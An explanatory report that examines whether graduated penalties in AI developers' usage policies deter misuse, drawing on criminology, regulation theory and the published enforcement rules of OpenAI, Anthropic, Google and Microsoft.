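# Do escalating penalties for breaking AI usage policies deter misuse?

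## What is graduated enforcement, and what would count as deterrence?

Graduated enforcement means penalties that grow heavier as a person repeats a violation or commits a worse one. AI developers use it to enforce their usage policies, the rules on what people may not do with their models. The penalties usually start with a blocked request or a warning, continue with a suspension (a temporary loss of access) and end with a ban (a permanent one). No public study has directly measured whether this stops people from misusing AI services, so most of the relevant evidence comes from criminology and social platforms.

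In a hypothetical case, a small firm sells a writing assistant that runs on a large developer's model. The firm is an API customer, meaning that its software sends each request to the model through an application programming interface, which lets one program use another. One of the firm's users, whom the developer would call an end user, keeps asking for emails that impersonate a bank. The developer warns this person, suspends them for a week when the requests continue, and then bans them, after which the requests stop.

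There are four possible explanations for this, and the developer's records look the same under each. The user may have decided that another attempt was not worth the penalty. They may still want the emails but have no way to get them. They may have taken the same requests to a new account or to another company's model. Or they may still be misusing the writing assistant through a colleague's login, in blander wording that the developer's filters miss. Only the first case is deterrence, although the developer might count any of them as a success.

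### The rules, and who bears the penalty

A usage policy is more binding than most of what a developer publishes about a model. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) contrasts such policies with model cards, which describe a model's intended uses but are not enforceable contracts. It also distinguishes usage policies from API policies, which govern how a customer behaves on the API but not the content the customer generates with a particular model.

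Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models covers individuals who use the company's apps, businesses that build on its API, and those businesses' end users. Anthropic may warn suspected violators or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. The company also runs filters that block some outputs in real time, but under the policy, running into a block is not in itself a violation. Strikes, which are recorded violations that count towards the next, heavier penalty, are therefore a better measure of offences than blocked requests.

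Penalties can fall on an end user, an account or a whole organisation. The developer needs the API customer's help to single out one end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks customers to attach a safety identifier to each request, a stable code that lets OpenAI trace activity to one person. If the writing-assistant firm sends these codes, the developer can cut off only the would-be phisher. If it doesn't, the whole firm could temporarily lose access, because OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards allow it to suspend an entire organisation that has not set up identifiers. Organisation-level penalties also affect people who did nothing wrong, and Anthropic has a review process for members in good standing whose organisation it has put on hold.

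Whether a penalty falls on the end user or the firm matters for deterrence because it changes who has something to lose. Penalizing the end user gives that person a reason to stop. If the penalty falls on the firm, the firm has a reason to police its users, but the person who wrote the requests may lose only one of several writing assistants.

### Deterrence, incapacitation and displacement

Criminologists have long separated the effects that the invented case combines. In *Deterrence*, Nagin uses "incapacitation" for the crimes that imprisonment prevents by physically isolating the offender. General deterrence is the effect of a threatened punishment on anyone who might offend. Specific deterrence is the effect of punishment on the person who undergoes it, though Nagin warns that the term can mislead because the experience may increase later offending. A review he co-wrote found that prison,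 compared with non-custodial sentences, either had no effect on reoffending or slightly increased it.

On AI services, deterrence means that a person chooses not to break the usage policy because of the penalty they expect. Incapacitation means that they cannot break it because they have lost access. A ban incapacitates less reliably than prison does, because a banned person can open another account. How far it incapacitates them depends on how much money, time and effort they need to regain equivalent access. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) treats bans this way. Its hypothetical developer suspends a user who keeps making suspicious requests, then warns and bans them if the requests continue. When the developer estimates the remaining risk, it counts each ban as extra hours of work for the violator, and it sets the number of hours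 by having a separate team try to get past its identity checks.

General deterrence also requires that other people hear about the penalty. When a moderator removes a comment on ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, a public notice of the removal remains, whereas a warning email from an AI developer is seen only by its recipient. Unless developers publicise their penalties or users talk about them, other would-be violators have little reason to fear them.

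Deterrence can also be partial. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014) reports two experiments in which some computers showed intruders a warning banner. The banner made intrusions significantly shorter, but it did not end them immediately or make them less frequent. A yes-or-no measure of reoffending would have missed this effect. It would also count an AI user as a repeat violator even if a warning led them to ask for less, or for something less dangerous.

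Displacement means misuse continues through another account, reseller, developer or model. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five forms for ordinary crime, in which offenders change the place, time, target, method or type of offence. It reserves the term for people who adapt to keep offending. If new offenders take the place of those who were caught, that is called replacement, and it can't be blamed on a ban of one fraudster in the same way. Displacement need not cancel the benefit of enforcement. In the Center's example, 100 fewer crimes in the target area and 50 more in a comparison area leave a net reduction of 50. Harm matters as well as volume, so a banned user who ends up with a much weaker model may be less dangerous.

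According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, research on police work has found that displacement is the exception, and that where it does occur, it is usually smaller than the gains. This finding may not apply well to AI misuse, because somebody who switches chatbots may need only an email address, while a burglar who moves to another district has to learn new streets.

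### Who breaks the rules

The same penalty will land very differently on different people, and five kinds of violator cover most of the ground.

Careless users break a rule they did not know or did not understand. They seem to be common on social platforms. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) describes a short lesson that lets first-time violators clear a strike. Among those who answered its survey, nearly 50% on Facebook and over 44% on Instagram said they hadn't known the rule. The true share among all violators is probably lower, because people trying to clear their record have a reason to plead ignorance and the scheme excluded severe violations. Still, a careless user who stops after a warning may simply have learned the rule. That is a good result, but it is education rather than deterrence, and it gives no reason to think a heavier penalty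 would have worked better.

Curious testers want to see what a model will do. Maimon's *Evidence Based Cyber Security Suggestions and Recommendations for Building Cyber Resiliency* lists excitement, challenge, learning and exploration among the motives of computer hackers, and there is no reason to expect people who probe chatbots to be very different. A blocked request may be part of the fun for them, but losing an account they also use for work would not be.

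The individual with harmful intent resembles the "novice actor" that Clymer and colleagues model, who has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They define a serious attempt as more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm. Someone making such an attempt may tolerate a lot of inconvenience, but delays and new obstacles could still exhaust their patience or money.

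Organised criminal and state groups have staff and budgets, and they can plan for the loss of accounts. Anthropic's policy specifically forbids coordinating malicious activity across several accounts. Commercial resellers have a different motive from all of these, which is to earn money by selling unofficial access to a developer's model through accounts they control. A ban is a business expense for a reseller, and worth risking as long as the account brings in more than it costs to replace. Some customers may be misusing the model, and others may just want a cheaper subscription.

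An average across these groups can mislead. If 90% of penalised users are careless, a developer could report that few people reoffend even if its warnings had no effect on the other 10%.

### What a fair test needs

If violations fall sharply among the users a developer warned, that is little evidence that the warnings worked unless there is a comparison group, because violations would probably have fallen anyway. People picked out at an unusually bad moment tend to look more normal when measured again, an effect called regression to the mean.

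McCleary, Gordon and colleagues (1978), in *A Reanalysis of UDIS*, explain it with dice. Someone rolls many pairs of dice, selects the pairs that total more than seven, and "treats" them by saying a magic phrase before rolling them again. A pair that first totaled ten has a 30 in 36 chance of a lower total on the second roll, so the phrase appears to work.

The same thing happens with violations. Imagine 10,000 users who each break a usage policy once a month on average, at random times. In any month, about 800 of them will by chance commit three or more violations, averaging 3.3 each. The developer warns these 800. The next month they return to their usual average of 1, a fall of 70%, even if none of them read the warning. Now suppose the developer had warned only half of them, chosen at random, and the warned half fell to 0.8 while the unwarned half fell to 1. The warning would have cut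 violations by 20%, but a before-and-after comparison of the warned users alone would have shown a 76% fall. Real users differ in how often they offend, which makes the spurious fall smaller than in this example but does not eliminate it.

Researchers have made this mistake with real offenders. In an evaluation of correctional programmes for young offenders in Illinois, monthly police contacts per 100 youths fell by 71%, from 60.5 in the three months before the intervention to 17.7 in the three months after release. The evaluators took this as a sign that the programmes suppressed crime. McCleary and colleagues re-examined the evaluation and concluded that regression to the mean and growing older probably explained most of the fall. In two earlier experiments with control groups, offending had dropped by about 80% in both the treated and control groups.

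A widely quoted figure from social media has the same weakness. Bickert (2023), in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, reported that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not violate Facebook's policies again within 60 days, and inferred that most people respond well to a warning and explanation. That may be true, but someone who breaks a rule at random about once every nine months has an 80% chance of going 60 days without a violation even if they are never warned.

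Comparison groups can also show that a penalty worked when it seems to have failed. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study of spam on the streaming site Twitch. Spam from other users rose after moderators banned spammers, but it rose far more in comparable periods without bans.

Assigning penalties at random would give the cleanest comparison, but few developers would leave a dangerous user unpunished for an experiment. Srinivasan and colleagues ruled out randomisation on ChangeMyView for practical and ethical reasons, and used delays in moderation instead. Moderators often took hours to remove a comment, and some users kept posting in the meantime. Those users had broken a rule but had not yet been penalised, so the researchers could separate the effect of the removal from other effects, such as a heated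 argument cooling down by itself. An AI developer whose staff take a day to confirm a violation would have similar data in its logs. Another option is to compare people on either side of a threshold. One study that Nagin reviews did this for California's "three strikes" law. It found that people with two strike convictions had arrest rates about 20% lower than people who were tried for a second strike offence but convicted of a lesser one.

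A fair test also needs a fixed follow-up period. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics' *2018 Update on Prisoner Recidivism* (2018) requires a starting event, a measure of failure and a predefined end date. The choice of end date can greatly change the measured rate. The National Institute of Justice's *Measuring Recidivism* (2008, later updated) reports that 68% of state prisoners released in 2005 were arrested again within three years and 83% within nine. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), a study of social media comments, follows users for 7 and 28 days. It separates first-time offenders, who got only a warning, from repeat offenders, who also lost posting rights for 24 hours.

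For an AI service, the natural statistic is the repeat violation rate, which is the share of penalised users caught violating again within a stated period. The *Framework for Defining and Measuring Recidivism* (2022) includes only people who have completed the follow-up period in the denominator. This rule is sensible, but it causes a problem when the penalty itself removes people from view. In the Illinois data, 103 youths, more than a fifth of the sample, were missing from the follow-up, and they were on average the most active offenders. Bans could distort a developer's figures in the same way, because removing the worst violators makes the remaining users look better behaved even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

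What counts as failure matters just as much. JohnJayREC's *Recidivism* (2026) points out that police track rearrests, probation offices track revocations and prisons track readmissions, with no universal standard. A developer could count flagged requests, confirmed strikes or second bans, and get three different rates. All three depend on detection. If users learn from a warning which phrases trigger the filter, flagged requests will fall while the misuse continues.

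The hardest requirement for AI services is linking one person's accounts. Without that link, a service can't tell a user who returned under a new name from one who gave up. Safety identifiers only partly solve this problem. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends them but doesn't require them, and tells API customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also lets customers decide whether to pass on user IDs. If a customer creates identifiers from email addresses, a user who returns with a new address gets a new identifier.

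Even a developer that looks for returning users can miss one. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who, according to DW, killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge the following February. In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice president of global policy said that the company had a system for detecting repeat violators, but discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public (O'Leary, 2026). The letter does not give the date of the second account or describe its use, so we cannot tell from it whether the ban changed the attacker's behaviour. Before the name became public, however, someone relying on OpenAI's records could have concluded that this user had stopped.

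## What penalties do AI developers apply, and in what order?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish some account of how they penalise customers who break their rules. OpenAI's is the most detailed and the only one with a timetable. None of them lets customers work out how many more violations would lose them access, as drivers can with points on a licence. The companies rewrite these rules every few months, so any description of them needs a date.

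### OpenAI's API rules for biology and chemistry

OpenAI introduced its main API enforcement procedure with GPT-5 and uses it mostly against risky biology and chemistry requests. As OpenAI described it in late November 2026, automated classifiers sort requests by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated time, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

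Those seven days are a grace period. Suppose someone repeatedly asks the writing assistant from the earlier example how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The firm that sells the assistant has about a week to find and stop this person. If it does, the firm keeps its access and the requests end. The firm acted under the threat of losing access, but the user wasn't necessarily deterred, because they lost the means to continue.

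OpenAI can also act against the end user directly, using different steps. A chatbot normally streams its answer, displaying it piece by piece as the model produces it. For a user who may be violating the rules, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs more checks. The answer starts to appear only if it passes. OpenAI calls this an "initial, lower-consequence intervention" and suggests that developers show a loading spinner during the wait. A user who sees a spinner will probably blame a slow server, so the delay by itself is unlikely to deter anyone.

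At the next step, OpenAI blocks a user's safety identifier from its models when it has high confidence that the user violated its policies. Every later request with that identifier returns an error, and OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". The organisation gets an email and a week to fix the problem, but its end user can go from a delayed answer to a permanent block.

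Whether the end user receives a warning in between depends partly on the firm. In June 2026 OpenAI did not mention warning notices for individual identifiers. By late November it was telling developers how to route warnings and deactivation notices for an identifier to their own support or investigation staff. A firm could pass such a warning on to the user or simply close the account.

### What a safety identifier can and cannot do

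OpenAI can block one end user instead of the whole firm only if the firm sends safety identifiers. The firm creates each identifier by hashing the user's email address or internal ID, which turns it into a string of characters that doesn't reveal the original. It attaches the same string to every request from that user.

The block applies to the user's identifier string, so it works only if the firm stops that person from opening a new account. OpenAI recommends that applications require users to register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. If violations continue, the whole organisation can still lose its access.

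Some identifiers are weaker than others. As of August 2026, OpenAI allowed applications that people can try without logging in to send a session ID as the identifier. A block on a session ID would presumably last only until the person started a new session. Identifiers also don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so a firm that uses one API for text and another for images has to send the same string to both for OpenAI to connect a user's text requests to their image requests.

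### The separate rules for cybersecurity

OpenAI treats hacking-related requests differently from biology-related ones. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, as of late November 2026, extra safeguards apply to API models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to these models. If a firm sends identifiers for its users, OpenAI may revoke only the affected user's access, after human review and warnings. OpenAI does not promise end users a human review or warnings under its biology procedure.

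The cybersecurity rules also include a seven-day period, but it seems to differ from the one in the biology rules, which is the time a firm has before it loses access. Under the cybersecurity rules, OpenAI tells customers who want their access back "before the 7-day period ends" to contact support. It doesn't define the period further, but the wording suggests that the firm or user loses access for a week.

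One likely reason for the milder penalty is that a company testing its own network asks many of the same questions as an attacker would. OpenAI says it is still calibrating these systems and that they may sometimes flag legitimate research. Approved security professionals can apply for a trusted-access programme that reduces the blocks.

OpenAI may also block a single suspicious request from customers with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which it doesn't keep their data. The block sometimes comes partway through an answer, and OpenAI may still limit the user or organisation once the thresholds are met. OpenAI doesn't explain the extra measure, but a plausible reason is that reviewers have much less to look at afterwards if the prompts weren't stored, so it matters more to stop a bad request immediately.

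OpenAI has another set of safeguards for Codex, its coding agent. According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an April blog post (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking abilities. After repeated flags, it could send all of an account's requests there until the user qualified for trusted access or the restriction ended. In November 2026, OpenAI still listed rerouting to a fallback model as something a flagged user might see.

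Rerouting is an unusual penalty because the user keeps the account, though OpenAI could still close it. An ordinary programmer gets worse code for a while, and an attacker gets a model that is less useful for attacks. If the attacker keeps trying, OpenAI can see the attempts, whereas a banned attacker might return under a name that OpenAI doesn't recognise.

### Warnings, suspensions and closures in ChatGPT

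ChatGPT's penalties come closest to the textbook series of escalating penalties. According to OpenAI in mid-November 2026, a warning notifies account holders that their activity may conflict with the rules but doesn't restrict their access. Common reasons for a warning include harmful content, harassment, attempts to get around safety filters, and use of the API for spam or phishing. The heavier penalties are temporary safety suspensions and permanent closures, and OpenAI can close an account for either a policy violation or repeated misuse.

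Some of OpenAI's warnings include a deadline, and OpenAI may close the account if the user hasn't fixed the problem by then. OpenAI doesn't commit to giving a set number of warnings or to suspending an account before closing it. It weighs legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any past or repeat violations when deciding on a penalty, which leaves its staff a lot of discretion.

Most people who trigger the filters probably never reach the later penalties. OpenAI says that, on its services for individuals, it typically responds to problematic content by warning the user or blocking the prompt, and bans accounts for egregious behaviour only in "a very limited set of circumstances".

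### Offences that lead straight to a ban

OpenAI bans users for some first offences. According to *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (September 2025), the company bans any user who tries to generate or upload child sexual abuse material and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States.

OpenAI is more lenient with firms that build on its API for the same offence. If one of a firm's users attempts it, OpenAI notifies the firm and gives it a chance to ban that user. OpenAI bans the firm only if the firm fails to remedy a persistent pattern. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, as it stood in August 2026, only recommends that developers "consider" permanent bans, using information such as email addresses and device IDs, and watch for offenders who try to come back.

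Helping to commit violence is the other main exception. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) announced a zero-tolerance policy for it. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained reviewers read it in context, because a novelist and a would-be attacker can use similar words. If the reviewers decide that the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and take steps to stop them opening new ones. These last measures matter in cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the attacker had a second account.

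These offences aren't as separate from the ordinary series of penalties as "zero tolerance" suggests. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI was also directing ChatGPT users to guidance on temporary suspensions over concerns about violence, and on warnings and suspensions for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI doesn't explain in its general rules when it uses these lighter penalties. Perhaps it uses them when it suspects a violation but hasn't confirmed one, or when the content isn't in the worst category.

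There is hardly any escalation to study for the gravest misuse, because OpenAI takes away all the access it can after a person's first confirmed offence and has no heavier penalty of its own for a second. It can refer someone to the police, but OpenAI says most of its enforcement actions stay between the company and the user. Whether such a person misuses AI again depends mainly on whether they can regain access or find another model. Warnings and suspensions can only be tested on people who did something less serious, or whom OpenAI was less sure about.

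### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's usage policy lists possible penalties, from warnings to termination, but sets no order for them. As of late November 2026, Anthropic said that it warns users if it believes their prompts violate the policy, and that repeated violations are one reason for a ban. Other reasons include opening an account from an unsupported location, so a person can be banned without asking Claude for anything harmful. A banned user can still log in to appeal, export their data or delete the account.

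Anthropic warns API customers when violations across their whole account reach certain thresholds. If the threshold were a simple count, a firm with 1,000 users where one person made 50 forbidden requests would receive the same warning as a firm of the same size where 50 people made one each. The first firm could solve its problem by removing one user, while the second might need to explain the rules better to everybody.

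Google's listed responses to misuse of the Gemini API run from light to heavy. In *Abuse monitoring*, as of February 2026, Google said it may email the customer to understand what they are doing, temporarily limit usage or suspend access and, as a last resort and for serious violations, close the account. Closure can extend to other Google services, which could make it a much heavier penalty than losing a chatbot, since many people keep their email and documents with Google.

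Google's rules for Vertex AI, its platform for cloud customers, are shorter. As of September 2025, Google might ask a customer for clarification, and could suspend or terminate access to Vertex AI or Google Cloud if the customer failed to address the problem or if the abuse was recurring or severe. Google logged only some customers' prompts for abuse monitoring, and exempted customers with invoiced billing accounts. Larger businesses typically pay by invoice, so Google may have been able to see less of what some of its biggest customers were doing.

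Google has used a narrower penalty than its rules permit. In February 2026 it blocked accounts that were running other applications through Antigravity, its coding tool. Techzine's *Google intervenes in heavy use of Antigravity and Gemini* reports that those accounts could still use other Google services. Google objected to overuse of computing power rather than to dangerous requests. Many affected developers replied that the terms did not explicitly forbid what they had done.

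Microsoft says the most about how it judges a pattern of behaviour. As of April 2026, it scored customers of its Azure cloud service on how often harmful content appeared in their prompts and the model's answers, how severe it was and whether it seemed intentional. Repeated attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, known as jailbreaks, were likely to raise the score. An AI model usually reviewed the flagged material, and people reviewed some of the unclear cases. Once Microsoft confirmed the abuse, it emailed the customer, who typically had a chance to explain or fix the problem. Customers who did neither, or whose abuse was severe or recurring, could face suspension or termination.

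In *Azure AI Foundry*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, Le (2026) describes being blocked after running a small batch of requests. Le had read that such blocks clear by themselves and had waited several days. A Microsoft moderator replied that the abuse-detection system had "temporarily blocked" the resource and that Le should appeal. So a "temporary" block at Microsoft can last until somebody reviews it, while one under OpenAI's cybersecurity rules seems to last a week.

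Microsoft also leaves more of the handling of individual end users to its customers than OpenAI does. Since March 2024, it has given customers information about potentially abusive end users through a preview feature described in *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service* (Qiyang, 2024). OpenAI itself uses similar information to block end users.

| Developer, service and date | First step | Middle steps | Last step | Unit penalised | Published time limits |
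|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, biology and chemistry (Nov 2026) | Delayed answer for a user; error and warning email for an organisation | None stated | Loss of model access | End user or organisation | Usually 7 days before an organisation loses access; identifier blocks are permanent for now |
| OpenAI API, cybersecurity (Nov 2026) | Warning before an end user loses access | Temporary loss of access | None stated | End user or organisation | Apparently 7 days without access |
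| OpenAI, ChatGPT (Nov 2026) | Warning | Temporary suspension | Account closure | Account | No general limit; some warnings set a deadline |
| Anthropic (Nov 2026) | Warning | Throttling, limits or suspension, in no stated order | Ban | User account, API account or organisation | None |
| Google, Gemini API (Feb 2026) | Email to the customer | Usage limits, temporary suspension | Account closure, possibly including other Google services | Account | None |
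| Google, Vertex AI (Sept 2025) | Request for clarification | Suspension | Termination, possibly including Google Cloud | Customer | None |
| Microsoft, Azure (April 2026) | Email and a chance to explain or fix the problem | Suspension | Termination | Customer | None |

### What developers keep to themselves

None of the four companies publishes its thresholds for penalties. The obvious reason is that a determined violator who knew the limits would know exactly how much they could get away with. But the secrecy also means that an ordinary customer who gets a warning from Anthropic or OpenAI can't look up how many violations led to it or how many more would lead to a suspension.

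The companies say just as little about whether strikes expire. OpenAI came closest to publishing an expiry rule in a June 2026 article, but the rule covered extra safety checks rather than strikes. If an account had made many risky biology or cybersecurity requests, OpenAI might run these checks on everything the account did. The checks would stop once recent activity no longer met the criteria and a temporary period had ended, and new risky requests could extend that period. The late July revision, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, omits this passage, though the rule may well still apply.

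Google keeps Gemini API prompts and answers for 55 days to detect violations. That limit doesn't determine when a warning expires, because Google could delete a prompt and still keep a record that it had warned the person who wrote it. Google doesn't say how long it keeps such records.

Some users say they aren't told what they did wrong. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer describes appealing a warning and getting a reply that identified neither the prompt nor the part of the policy at issue. Another user, who posted *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email* there, asked OpenAI for the same information. Both say they are innocent, and it's impossible to tell from their complaints how common the problem is. If the complaints are accurate, though, the warnings gave these users little idea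 which behaviour to change.

OpenAI aims to review reports, appeals and complaints from UK users within 10 business days. A seven-day cybersecurity restriction could therefore end before OpenAI has reviewed an appeal against it.

The secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether the penalties work. The study of California's "three strikes" law could compare people on either side of a threshold because the law specified the threshold. Outside researchers can't do that when an AI developer doesn't publish its thresholds. They could instead compare behaviour before and after a rule change, but they would need to know when the rule changed, and a rewritten help page shows only when the wording changed.

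## When should escalating penalties deter, and when can they not?

A penalty deters only people who expect to lose more from it than they would gain by breaking the rule. The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its standard form. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, a penalty deters a violation when:

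benefit < chance of being caught × loss if caught

Suppose a phisher uses an AI writing assistant, and each phishing email is worth $2 more to them than what they could have earned some other way. The developer catches one request in ten, and getting caught costs the phisher $15. The expected loss is $1.50 per email, so the phisher carries on. Doubling either the share of requests caught or the cost of getting caught would raise the expected loss to $3, which is more than each email is worth.

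The benefit need not be money. Becker includes psychic income, so the formula also covers the curious tester who enjoys outwitting a filter.

Becker also asked how the state could deter crime most cheaply. Catching people takes police and courts, whereas a heavier fine costs the state almost nothing extra. If offenders respond only to the expected loss, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish those few very severely. AI developers can't copy this policy, because the most they can usually take away is access to their services. Once the penalty is a ban, a developer can raise the expected loss only by catching more violations or by making access harder to regain.

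### Certainty and severity

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the loss. Judges and others with experience of the courts have generally thought that the chance of being caught matters more. Becker shows that they would be right if offenders like taking risks, because such people mind a rare, heavy loss less than a frequent, light one when the average loss is the same.

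Nagin agrees that certainty matters more than severity, but narrows the claim to the certainty of being caught. He cites several studies in which much heavier punishments made little difference. In Richmond, Virginia, the authorities began sending gun offenders with felony records to federal prosecutors, which meant far longer prison sentences but had no apparent effect on gun crime. In Florida, offending did not fall significantly when young people turned 18 and came under the harsher adult courts. Ignorance of the law probably doesn't explain such results. In a national survey, young men who reached the age for adult court raised their estimate of the risk of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less.

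More policing does seem to reduce crime. In a randomised experiment that Nagin describes, police roughly doubled their patrols at some high-crime locations, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%.

This evidence applies only partly to AI services. Nagin argues that the certainty of being caught deters people partly because an arrest can lose them a job or the respect of friends and family, whatever the sentence. A flag on a chatbot account has few consequences of this kind. If the phisher signed up under a made-up name, the people whose opinion they care about may never find out.

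Certain punishment also has to be unpleasant to deter people. In an experiment on unpaid court fines, the threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, gave people a powerful incentive to pay. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin points out that they named it after the cells rather than the certainty of punishment. Better detection will deter few people from misusing AI if those who are caught lose almost nothing.

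Nagin also thinks that police deter mainly by being visible, rather than by catching people afterwards. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, robberies rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Chatbot misuse resembles fraud in that the user can't see who is watching. A blocked request is probably the closest thing to a visible police patrol. A developer that silently logs violations may catch more people without making anyone more cautious.

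### The case for starting lightly

If heavier penalties add little deterrence, a developer loses little by starting with light ones. Other researchers have argued that starting with light penalties also has advantages.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. Life Itself's *Elinor Ostrom's 8 Principles for Managing a Commons* lists graduated sanctions among the principles she identified. According to *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, the penalty in such communities depends on the seriousness and context of the offence, and it comes from other users or from officials who answer to them. A farmer who takes too much water in a dry week might pay a small fine to his neighbours, and he knows that they will be watching him afterwards.

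The best-known argument for escalation comes from business regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, propose an "enforcement pyramid". The regulator begins with persuasion and moves up only if the firm doesn't comply. Most cases should end near the bottom. In their example, the steps after persuasion are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence.

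They put persuasion first for several reasons. It takes fewer resources than punishment, so a mine inspector can spend more time in mines and less in court. Many managers want to obey the law, and treating them as crooks insults them and can make them less cooperative. Heavy punishment also encourages firms to look for loopholes, which leads regulators to write ever more detailed rules.

The lighter steps also make the heavy ones more believable. Some regulators can only revoke a licence. When that would take a television station off the air, they will hardly ever do it, and the station knows this. An AI developer that could only cut off a whole firm would have the same problem if one of the firm's 1,000 customers was phishing.

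The pyramid still needs severe penalties at the top. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked on price controls in the United States during the Second World War. He thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5% would try to evade it and the other 75% would probably obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. These figures were his impressions, and the evidence behind the pyramid comes largely from interviews, observation and game theory. That evidence gives good reason to treat different people differently, but a developer can't use it to estimate how much misuse a warning will prevent.

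Miceli (2013), in *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, observes that rising penalties are widespread but that economists have struggled to explain them. In the model in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1991), people can offend up to twice, and the best fine for the second offence depends on what offenders gain. One of the model's four cases can favour heavier fines for repeat offenders, another can favour lighter ones, and the other two favour no change.

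Three of the arguments that do favour escalation could apply to AI services:

- **A record makes the next offence more expensive.** Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence*, point out that someone considering a first offence faces both an immediate penalty and a heavier one if they are caught again. Even a warning that takes nothing away today therefore has a cost, because it leaves the user one step closer to a ban.
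- **Honest people have accidents.** In a discussion paper also called *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, law-abiding people sometimes break the rule by mistake. If the benefit of the offence is large, penalties should rise with each offence. Rising penalties don't make a life of crime less attractive in this model, but they make honesty more attractive, presumably because an honest person who slips once pays little.
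- **The enforcer doesn't know who it is dealing with.** Miceli's own explanation starts from the enforcer's uncertainty about how much offenders gain. An AI developer has this problem with every first flag, which could come from a confused student or a determined fraudster. If the same person does it again after a clear warning, confusion becomes less likely.

All these arguments depend on the offender keeping one identity, because a second offence can't bring a heavier penalty if nobody can connect it to the first. The farmer can't come back to the irrigation system as a stranger, and Ostrom's principles begin with clear boundaries around the group.

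Ayres and Braithwaite themselves expect persuasion to fail when a regulator deals just once with a firm that cares only about profit, because such a firm will always cheat. Disposable accounts turn a long relationship between a developer and a user into a series of these single encounters.

The assumption fits API customers much better than their end users. The firm behind the writing assistant has code, contracts and paying customers that depend on its developer account, and it can't easily keep starting over as a new firm. The phisher who uses the assistant may have only a login to lose. The firm may still try to stall, since Ayres and Braithwaite discuss research showing that firms can gain by dragging out negotiations when delay brings no heavier penalty. A deadline such as OpenAI's usual seven days removes much of that gain.

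### When a new name costs nothing

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when people can escape a bad reputation by taking a new name for free. In their model, a large group of players meet in random pairs, round after round. If both players cooperate, each gets one point, and if both cheat, neither gets anything. If only one cheats, that player gets two points and the other loses one. Players can look up the history of any name, but they can't tell whether a new name belongs to a real newcomer.

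When players have permanent names, everyone can welcome newcomers and punish those who cheated in the previous round. Players who expect to stay for a while then lose more from the punishment than they gain by cheating. But if players can change names freely, one can cheat, collect two points and return under a new name as a newcomer whom everyone welcomes.

The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anyone cheats. This threat keeps everyone honest in theory, but in practice one malicious player or one accidental violation would end cooperation for the whole group.

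A sturdier solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it until they have a record of their own. Players who cheat and start again under a new name have to go through this again, but so do honest newcomers when they first join. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than this one. If a tenth of the players are replaced in each round, their formula gives a best possible average of about 0.95 points per round, compared with 1 point under permanent names.

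Dues take many forms in practice. Friedman and Resnick give the example of an eBay seller who waits for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but ships to established buyers at once. An AI developer could impose dues by giving new accounts low usage limits or by withholding its most capable models from them for the first month. Either would slow the returning phisher but also inconvenience every honest new customer.

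Friedman and Resnick also consider an entry fee. When some users are much richer than others, a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat can keep out poor but honest people. For an AI service, a $50 charge would put off many students but hardly any organised criminals.

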